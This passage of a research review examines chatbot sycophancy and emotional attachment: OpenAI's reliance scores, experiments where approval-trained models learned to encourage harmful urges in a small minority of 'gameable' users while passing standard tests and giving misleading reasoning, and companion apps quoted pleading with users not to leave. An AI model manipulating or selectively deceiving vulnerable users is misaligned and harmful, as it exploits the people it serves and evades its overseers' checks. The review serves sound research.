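| November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August version | 68.8% |
| | GPT-5 Instant, October version | 98.6% |
| | GPT-5.1 Instant | 94.5% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% |
| | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% |
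| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.1% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.5% |

The biggest improvement came with the October 2025 version, which OpenAI developed with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) makes clear that the test conversations were deliberately hard. A score of 50.7 per cent therefore does not mean that half of ordinary replies encouraged dependence. The August version's score rose to 68.8 per cent in the next report, two weeks later, which suggests that the test or its grading had changed. Scores are thus comparable only within a report.

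OpenAI described GPT-5.1 as "more conversational" than its predecessor, and the share of replies that broke the policy rose from 1.4 to 5.5 per cent. Live tests also suggested that the newer model did worse, though OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports low statistical confidence in that result. A friendlier manner may have made the model more likely to encourage attachment, but the two models differed in other ways too.

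OpenAI reported another improvement in the score for its next model, GPT-5.2, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. Later changes were small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol as comparable to the June update of GPT-5.5 on emotional reliance, although Sol scored lower, and reports that live experiments showed no increase in bad replies. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in a separate test for teenagers. It also refused fewer harmless requests while handling harmful ones more safely, so reducing refusals need not make a model less safe.

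None of these tests includes GPT-4o, so they can't show how much the warm model encouraged reliance. But outside experts who reviewed more than 1,800 replies in sensitive conversations found 39 to 52 per cent fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

ChatGPT has so many users that even rare emotional attachment involves many people. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15 per cent of users. With 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 1.2 million.

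### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. Heath recounts in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that users missed the old model so much that the company quickly brought it back. Some complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" inside the company. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. That month Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and users can now choose its personality. OpenAI released the more conversational GPT-5.1 in November. The timing suggests a commercial motive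 for the warmer tone, but the newspaper does not show that OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 to meet the target.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Silberling (2026) notes in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users had already begun building their own versions.

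Similar reactions had followed a change to the companion app Replika in February 2023. After Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children, the app abruptly stopped engaging in erotic role-play, so companions that had reciprocated began to refuse. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, who compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Across 54,861 posts, the share with negative sentiment rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT.

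Anger and sadness about loss also rose, and users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Of the posts expressing this loss, about 20 per cent of those about Replika and 15 per cent of those about ChatGPT used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". The researchers classified the language of the posts without diagnosing the users. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users, and some of the negative posts about GPT-5 may have been about faults unrelated to its tone.

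Other ChatGPT users found the flattery irritating. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025, after GPT-5's release. Some people complained that ChatGPT praised every question. One wrote that GPT-5 agreed with everything, although others found it cold. People who were isolated, traumatised or struggling with their mental health often sought affirming replies and valued them as support.

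A company that makes its model less affirming therefore risks losing some of its most attached users, even if many others welcome the change. Letting people choose the model's personality reduces that risk, but it also lets those most likely to become dependent pick the most affirming one.

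## Simulated users whose approval can be won by harmful replies

In 2024, the year before OpenAI's April 2025 update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues ran a more controlled test of training on user approval, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small open models on the approval of simulated users, some of whom approved when a chatbot encouraged them to do something harmful. The models are now old, but the experiment is still the most direct test of whether training on such approval can undo a model's safety training.

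### The training loop

The main model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it replied to thousands of simulated users. A second language model, usually another copy of Llama 3 8B, rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, so a reply with an even chance of a 6 or an 8 scored 7.

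The top sixteenth of conversations became thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth became thumbs-down examples. Training with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation made the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. This method suits thumbs data because it learns from single replies marked good or bad. The updated model then started another round with new users.

These labels are relative, so the ten replies that users like best become thumbs-up examples even if all 160 are harmless. The model can therefore start drifting towards harmful replies before it has written any.

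Williams and colleagues built four settings. The therapy-like and political conversations had one model reply each, and the other two settings had two.

| Setting | The user's situation | What won approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Wants to drink, gamble, steal or give in to another harmful urge | Support for the urge | To encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool always fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
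| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something risky | Trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Hints at an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

### Harmful validation in therapy-like conversations

The therapy-like conversations covered twelve problems, including gambling, smoking, theft and violence. Each conversation began with a profile of the user, presented as the chatbot's memory. The profile listed details such as age, job, history and character traits. The user then described what was tempting them.

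Before training, Llama almost always responded acceptably. Within a few rounds, it encouraged the harmful behaviour and left out the consequences, and its replies became more extreme as training continued. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wanted to take medicine from work and sell it to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model replied that the plan was clever and that it was proud of her.

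That reply is both warm and sycophantic, but the researchers measured only the harm. They did not test whether the model became warmer in general or more likely to reciprocate affection. Their results are most informative about sycophancy and models losing their willingness to challenge or refuse a user.

Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same kind of training, so the result was not limited to Llama or to very small models.

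### How the model singled out 2 per cent of users

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rather hear a difficult truth, so they split the users into two groups. "Gameable" users rewarded harmful validation and had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others rewarded sound advice and had profiles suggesting independence.

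Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving properly with everyone else. It treated gameable users about as badly as when they were far more common.

The researchers also gave a trained model two versions of the same simulated user, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. The versions differed only in his character traits. When the profile described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, the model told him to take the drug. When it described him as willing to examine his addiction, the model praised him for staying off the drug for three days and challenged the idea that he needed it.

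A little arithmetic shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains *a* points of approval from a gameable user and loses *b* points from anyone else, and a share *p* of users are gameable. If the model can't tell users apart, harmful replies pay off on average only when

p × a > (1 − p) × b

If 2 per cent of users are gameable, *a* would have to be more than 49 times as large as *b*. But if the model can recognise gameable users, a harmful reply to one of them increases the model's reward whenever *a* is positive, however rare such users are.

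When a group of users is rare, the model still has fewer examples to learn from. In their forum post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more than the percentage. Two per cent of a million rated conversations is 20,000, so a large company could have plenty of data even on an unusual group.

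The profiles made gameable users easy to spot, so the researchers also tried other clues. In one test, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and learned this faster than when profiles described users as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first.

In another test, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with other users. Half the users in these additional tests were gameable, so the results don't show that a model could identify gameable users from such weak clues if they made up only 2 per cent of users.

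### Why ordinary tests missed the change

Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models. The sycophancy tests measured whether a model changed its quiz answers to suit the user and whether it praised a poem or argument more when the user liked it. Models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. With 2 per cent gameable users, the therapy model's scores did not differ at all from the original model's.

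These tests don't include people asking a therapist for permission to relapse, or profiles that show who is easily persuaded. A reader of the forum post suggested adding such profiles to the tests. One of the researchers expected this to reveal more of the harm, though probably not all of it.

The model's stated reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In the methamphetamine example, it wrote that it had to validate the man's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". The training had not rewarded return visits, so this explanation of the behaviour can't be accurate.

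### Safety data and filtering

Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75 per cent of the mix. It did improve the therapy model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores could have concluded that the problem was under control.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before they became training examples. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter solved the problem. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead tried to persuade users that they didn't want to book.

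In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to write them. The researchers think it extrapolated from the conversations that remained, where slightly more indulgent replies got higher ratings. Eventually the filter rejected almost every conversation the model produced. A developer who tracked the rejection rate would at least have had a clear warning to stop training.

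A later study, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), also trains models on a mix of gameable and non-gameable simulated users. It finds that whether safety training increases or reduces harmful behaviour depends on how the researchers design the environment. A safeguard that works in one simulated setting therefore needs testing in others.

### How realistic were the users?

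All of the feedback came from simulated users. Williams and colleagues defend this choice by saying that repeatedly retraining a model on real users would be expensive and, in settings like these, possibly unethical. They also argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real people would reward harmful replies. They cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers.

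More recent evidence suggests that such users exist. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

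This evidence about ratings is observational, and the researchers did not train a model on the ratings. A user might also have pressed thumbs-up because the same conversation contained useful advice. Still, the evidence makes the simulated feedback more plausible, because some real conversations that look harmful earn approval.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable. They accept that parts of their settings were unrealistic, including a booking tool that always failed and harmful actions that reliably led to better ratings. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. That is a reasonable defence, but the experiment assumes that users prefer harmful replies and tests only how training on that preference changes the model.

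The main experiments also had no separate reward for helpfulness or safety. Han and colleagues included both when they trained Meta AI on heart reactions from real users, and safety violations rose by little more than one percentage point. The two studies differ in many other ways, but a commercial model with competing rewards would probably change less than the simulated therapist did.

Conversations with one or two replies are also a poor model of a relationship that lasts for months. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long conversations improve. Manipulation could also earn less reward in long conversations, since a user who takes bad advice may come back angry, which a single rating given straight after the reply can't reflect.

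Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback, including Chai. But companion apps also attract people looking for close relationships and often let chatbots play unrestrained characters, so the overlap is weak evidence that the training caused those cases.

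### When the model can't see who wants validation

A newer experiment tests a model that can't easily identify the users who want validation. It builds on the system in *RLVER* (2025), which trains chat models for empathy using a simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. The system made a seven-billion-parameter model much better at empathetic conversation with little loss of general ability.

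Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, noticed that 24.6 per cent of RLVER's simulated users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They trained Qwen2.5 7B several times, varying the share of such users from none to half and keeping the rest of the training the same. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of these posters to be at fault.

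The original model told 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong and mentioned no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this rate at 34 to 36 per cent. When validation-seekers were included, the rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every ten points added to their share of the mix. This is strong evidence that the validation-seekers' approval caused the change, because the same training without them had almost no effect.

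The model did not lose its ability to tell who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues separated that ability from its general readiness to side with people, using two measures from signal-detection theory:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses, and F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher d′ means the model distinguishes better between the two groups, and a lower c means it endorses everyone more readily.

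The original model endorsed 61 per cent of the not-at-fault posters (H) and 34 per cent of the at-fault ones (F), which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07. According to one of the two AI judges, raising the share of validation-seekers from none to half lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12. Those changes would raise the original model's endorsement rates to about 79 per cent for not-at-fault posters and 50 per cent for at-fault ones.

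Asking for honesty made little difference. When at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, endorsement still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 for those who made no request. Because other people had rewarded validation, the model gave more of it even to people who wanted criticism.

When simulated users' goals were stated in words during training, the model learned to target them, much as Williams and colleagues' model had. It endorsed at least 96 per cent of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, but endorsed at-fault posters with other stated goals less often than the original model did. This result supports the earlier finding with a different model, reward and training method, but limits it to cases where the model has a usable clue to the user's goal.

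A chatbot with a detailed memory of its users probably has many clues about which of them will approve of harmful replies. One that has only a short opening message to go on may have to treat everyone alike. The same feedback could therefore produce hidden sycophancy towards some users in one product and sycophancy towards all users in another.

Standard tests again missed most of the change. The model had become more willing to excuse people, but its score on a test of emotional validation did not rise, because the test counts sympathetic replies even when they tell users they were wrong. A check on the model's tone would therefore not have revealed the problem.

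Zhang and colleagues also tested empathy-trained models released by other developers. Compared with the models they were built from, five of the six usable ones more often endorsed posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Those comparisons don't isolate the influence of the user mix, and the effect was not clear in one of the two models for which the researchers had predicted it. Their controlled experiments used simulated users and mostly one family of chat models.

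### Winning over customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, extended the idea from conversations to public messages. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, twenty simulated people chose between two messages. In one method, they fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice. In another, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought.

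GPT-4o then checked the messages for misrepresentation, populism, disinformation and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The rate of these problems rose in 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models. Some large percentage increases started from low rates. For example, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 per cent, from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8 to between 5.5 and 6.6 per cent.

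The results were less consistent when the researchers described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. The problems increased in only 13 of 20 comparisons, so the harm depends partly on whose approval the model is trained to win. Populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

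El and Zou also tested one trained model on real people, who 56.2 per cent of the time preferred its sales pitches to the untrained model's. This suggests approval from simulated customers can carry over to real ones. But the rate of misrepresentation in the model's pitches had risen only from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, far too little to explain the preference. Most of the improvement probably came from ordinary persuasive writing, so the model may not have needed the extra dishonesty to succeed.

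The study supports the general claim that training for approval can increase harmful content. It does not test whether models single out vulnerable people, because the writer had no information about individual readers. It also provides little evidence about affection or refusal.

### Refusals can weaken even when users praise them

If a model refuses less after training with simulated users, that does not prove the users rewarded compliance. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) instructed simulated users to accept refusals and respond positively. Early in training, the users praised the model for refusing harmful requests, yet Qwen3 14B still became more willing to grant them.

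Their method, self-distillation, uses no approval score. The model first predicts a reply given the user's feedback, then learns to make the same predictions without it. The updated model becomes the teacher for the next round. After repeated rounds on 20 harmful prompts, compliance on a separate test of harmful requests rose from 31 per cent to as much as 64 per cent. Replacing the user's feedback with the word "Excellent" raised compliance to as much as 97 per cent.

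Nobody knows exactly why this happens, and the researchers reported results from the training stage at which the models were most harmful. But a similar breakdown probably doesn't explain the results of the approval experiments. Zhang and colleagues' model barely changed when they trained it without validation-seekers. In Williams and colleagues' mixed experiments, a general breakdown in safety training would probably have affected the model's replies to non-gameable users too, but it still gave them sound advice.

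## Goodbyes and declarations of love in deployed chatbots

Few of the training studies measured reciprocation, so most of the evidence on it comes from researchers who observed deployed chatbots. Some recorded how companion apps reply to a goodbye, some read the chat logs of people who had declared love to a chatbot, and others tested how general assistants respond to affection. None of these researchers could vary the training, so their results are weaker evidence about the causes of a chatbot's behavior than about the behavior itself.

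### How companion apps answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched for 60 farewell phrases and found at least one in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and about 12 per cent with Flourish, a wellness app. The share passed half in the longest conversations, though longer conversations also have more chances to contain one of the phrases.

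The researchers then audited how six companion apps respond to goodbyes, collecting 200 replies from each app. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the chatbot before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

| App | Manipulative replies | Who the simulated user talked to |
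|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Popular characters, picked at random |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Popular characters, picked at random |
| Replika | 31.0% | A new companion each time |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | Popular characters, picked at random |
| Chai | 13.5% | Chatbots reached by an automated connection |
| Flourish | 0% | The app's one companion, reached by an automated connection |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4 per cent, the figure De Freitas and colleagues emphasise. With Flourish included, the average is 31 per cent.

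In 34 per cent of the manipulative replies, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In 21 per cent it implied that leaving would hurt it, and in 20 per cent it pressed the user to answer a question. In 16 per cent it hinted at something the user would miss by leaving, in 13 per cent it described physically holding the user back, and in 3 per cent it ignored the goodbye. Some replies fell into more than one group.

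These categories vary a lot in seriousness. "You're leaving already?" is something a friend might say, but it counts the same as a character grabbing the user's arm. The replies closest to reciprocation, in which the chatbot claims to need the user, made up about 8 per cent of all replies on the five apps. Even these don't quite fit the definition, because the simulated user had expressed no affection for the chatbot to return.

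The audit shows that a chatbot can behave this way with a new user, but four exchanges reveal little about long relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship unprompted. Some begged for love, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common this is, but it confirms that real users receive such messages too.

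### Do clinging replies keep people talking?

De Freitas and colleagues tested manipulative replies to goodbyes in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then sent a goodbye chosen from three options. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

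In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with an imaginary companion app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The last column of the table shows their average ratings on a 100-point scale.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
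| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five replies prolonged the conversation. The hint of one more thing to say had by far the largest effect, raising the number of messages by 1.31 standard deviations, compared with 0.43 to 0.67 for the other replies. It led to more than 15 times as many messages as the neutral farewell, though it kept people chatting for less than two minutes on average.

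Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. De Freitas and colleagues used these ratings to test whether a reply changed a feeling that was in turn associated with staying longer. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint on all three measures (time, messages and words). Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry participants protested in short bursts. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

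The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence about behaviour, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but only measured the feelings, which participants rated after the chat had ended. The result for curiosity and enjoyment still held up in a further experiment with 1,160 people, where the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 and left enjoyment at about 57. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of chat.

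The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants wrote back after a manipulative reply. About three quarters of them repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent answered politely. One told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol." That message would count as a success under a continuation signal like Chai's.

The experimenters told these participants when to say goodbye, so they had not really decided to leave. They were also paid, so some may have stayed to be cooperative. But both were also true of those who got the neutral farewell, and most of them left almost at once.

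The chatbot's reply strongly affected people's intention to stop using the app. Claiming to need the user raised this intention from 46 to 70, and physical restraint raised it to 74. The hint had no detectable effect on it, although people rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure trust directly, and what people say about an imaginary app may not match what they would do with a companion they like.

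If people act on these intentions, rewarding continuation would favour hints over declarations of need, and rewarding retention would favour hints even more. Jessie's plea gained the fewest extra messages of the five replies and put many people off, which is some reason to doubt that training for engagement would lead directly to reciprocation. But Jessie was a stranger, and the same plea might work much better on someone who has been attached to a companion for months and would feel guilty about leaving.

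### Romance in very long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had become far more involved with chatbots. It analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot use had caused psychological harm, according to the users or their families. GPT-4o accounted for 81 per cent of the messages for which the logs recorded the model.

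Participants came through a public survey, journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The sample therefore shows what happened in some severe cases, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users have such conversations. Two people account for nearly half of the messages.

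Google's Gemini 3 Flash labelled every message for behaviours such as expressing romantic interest or claiming to be sentient. On a sample of 560 judgements, it matched the majority of human raters 78 per cent of the time. When judging whether the chatbot had expressed romantic interest, it matched them on 19 of 20 messages.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as its average across all the logs to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. This is the most direct evidence of reciprocation in the logs. But romantic messages tend to cluster, and the average includes unromantic conversations such as long discussions of physics, so some of the increase may only reflect the difference between romantic conversations and other kinds.

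The best-known result concerns length. Messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, went with remaining conversations more than twice as long. For messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the remainder was more than 50 per cent longer. Moore and colleagues fitted this equation to the messages, separately for each behaviour:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message shows the behaviour, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

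The main quantity is exp(β₁), the expected number of remaining messages with the behaviour divided by the expected number without it. A β₁ of 0.7, for example, means about twice as many expected messages. The margins of error account for similarity between messages from the same person.

This equation can't show that romance made the conversations longer. The number of messages remaining is the total length times the fraction still to come, so once the equation adjusts for that fraction, what is left to explain is mostly the total length, which includes everything written before the romantic message.

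Suppose a 100-message conversation about work never turns romantic, while in a 1,000-message conversation the user declares love at message 500. Halfway through, the first has 50 messages left and the second has 500. The equation would link the declaration with ten times as many remaining messages, even though the second conversation was already five times as long as the entire first one before anyone mentioned love. So the result mostly means that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Moore and colleagues write that such topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

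Comparing conversations that had reached the same message number would solve part of the problem. The user's own feelings would remain a possible explanation, since a person in love is likely both to say so and to keep writing. To isolate the chatbot's influence, researchers would have to randomize its replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did with replies to goodbyes.

The label for romantic interest includes role-play, which makes it further difficult to interpret. One participant grew attached to a screenplay character the chatbot was playing, and fell in love after it wrote love letters in that role. Another repeatedly asked for sexual role-play. In such cases, users may have asked for the chatbot's first declarations, even if they later took them as real.

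### Turning down the role of partner

A chatbot can also respond to a declaration of love by setting a boundary, such as saying that it has no feelings or encouraging the user to spend time with other people. This is a form of refusal even when the user has made no explicit request, because the chatbot is declining a role.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, built a test of how models choose between the two. They started from 53 Reddit posts about companionship with ChatGPT and identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot, grieving or saying "I love you". Three language models then wrote example messages for 31 of these behaviours, giving 368 prompts in four categories:

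- **Assistant traits:** the user gives the chatbot a name or a personality.
- **User vulnerabilities:** the user is lonely, grieving or using the chatbot as a therapist.
- **Relationship and intimacy:** the user describes friendship, love or a preference for the chatbot over people.
- **Emotional investment:** the user talks to it regularly or feels that the relationship has grown.

Another model, Qwen3, rated each reply for four traits that reinforce companionship and four that set boundaries. The reinforcing traits are excessive agreement, human-like claims, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the chatbot as better than people. The boundary traits are resisting a human role, mentioning its limits as a program, mentioning the limits of its expertise, and directing the user to other people.

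Reinforcing traits were more common than boundaries in all four models tested. The difference was largest for Google's Gemma 3 and smallest for Microsoft's Phi-4, with OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in between. Kaffee and colleagues present the results as charts without stating the rates.

The models also differed in which prompts led them to set boundaries. On relationship prompts, Claude was the most likely to resist a human role and to point users towards other people. But Claude and Gemma set the fewest boundaries on prompts about vulnerability, while o3-mini and Phi-4 set more.

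The test doesn't give a clear rate of reciprocation, because one reply can be warm and also set a boundary. For example, when a user wrote that the chatbot was the only one who truly understood them, Claude said it was "genuinely glad" to help, then encouraged the user to nurture human relationships. Gemma said the message brightened its day "in a manner of speaking" and asked what else was on the user's mind, which is much closer to reciprocating. The test also counts follow-up questions as attempts to keep the user talking, and longer replies are more likely to show any of the traits it measures.

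Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) applied the same measures to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in *Beyond Small Talk*. They simulated users who shared increasingly personal matters, or became less personal again, and compared the models' replies with those of human supporters in similar conversations. All eight models scored higher than the human supporters for excessive agreement and for keeping the user talking. Some models scored higher than the human supporters for human-like claims, and others scored lower.

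Human supporters may have scored lower partly because they wrote less. The scores are also hard to compare with OpenAI's scores for emotional reliance. A question that keeps a sad user talking counts against a model in INTIMA but doesn't necessarily encourage dependence.

Kwok and colleagues also found that earlier messages can affect later replies. When users returned to small talk after a painful disclosure, 30 of 38 differences in the models' behaviour were still detectable four turns later, though typically at 58 per cent of their original size. A test that sends a single message in a new conversation, as INTIMA does, could therefore give a wrong idea of how a chatbot treats someone who has confided in it for an hour. The simulated users shared worries but did not declare love, so this experiment doesn't show how the newest models respond to a declaration.

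### Does any of this come from training?

Many researchers assume that deployed chatbots are trained for engagement. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes general chatbots as optimised for continuous engagement. Its evidence comes from interviews and diaries of 18 people who used chatbots for emotional support. This can show that users found it hard to stop, but not what reward the developers used. De Freitas and colleagues, more cautiously, leave open whether chatbots' clinging farewells come from optimisation or developers' instructions, or are a side effect of fine-tuning.

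Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid such replies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes this as evidence that manipulation is a design choice. That's fair, but developers could make that choice through the system prompt or the characters they offer as easily as through the reward.

The characters' descriptions are a strong alternative explanation on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, where the simulated users talked to randomly chosen popular characters. If someone has written a character as a possessive boyfriend, the model is following instructions when it forbids the user to leave. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), instructions to adopt an anxious attachment style made DeepSeek's replies more worried, and a dismissive style made both DeepSeek and GPT more distant, without any retraining.

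Companies also build romance and engagement into the product around the model. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines five companion apps, including Replika and Nomi. It describes levels to unlock, customised personalities and, on Replika, a diary that makes the character seem active while the app is closed. These features could make a user attached even if the developer had never trained the model for engagement.

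Fiction in the training text is another plausible source. Lovers in stories often beg each other to stay, and a model that has learned to continue such stories can produce the same lines without being rewarded for them. The reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm puts the action between asterisks, a common convention in online role-play. Chai's 2023 model had been fine-tuned on novels.

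For general assistants, Kaffee and colleagues attribute companionship-reinforcing replies to instruction tuning, the stage at which models learn to answer users, but they did not test the models before that stage. Yang and colleagues compared models before and after training on example replies and found that emotional validation rose sharply. This supports instruction tuning as a source of warmth, but they did not measure reciprocation.

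The comparison between apps gives little support for a simple link between engagement training and manipulative farewells. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that produced such farewells, even though its continuation labels marked down the last replies of a conversation, which might be expected to produce the highest rate. This evidence is weak, because Chai's models had changed since 2023 and its automated connection may not have offered the same characters as the app. Meta AI, which was trained on heart reactions, had the opposite habit of saying goodbye when nobody was leaving.

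A developer could settle much of this by giving the same character description to two models that differ only in how heavily their training weighted engagement, then saying goodbye to each. Two hundred goodbyes per model would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Chai and Character.AI. Researchers outside the companies rarely have access to such pairs of models, or even to users' conversations. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that is working from court documents and simulated chats because real chats are usually private.

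## Experiments that turn warmth up: effects on accuracy and on users

Outside researchers can rarely change the rewards used to train a commercial chatbot, but they can make a finished model warmer and see what else changes. Such experiments help to show what happens when a model becomes warmer, for instance because its developers rewarded heart reactions from users, but they can't establish whether engagement training makes models warm.

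### Warmer replies and more mistakes

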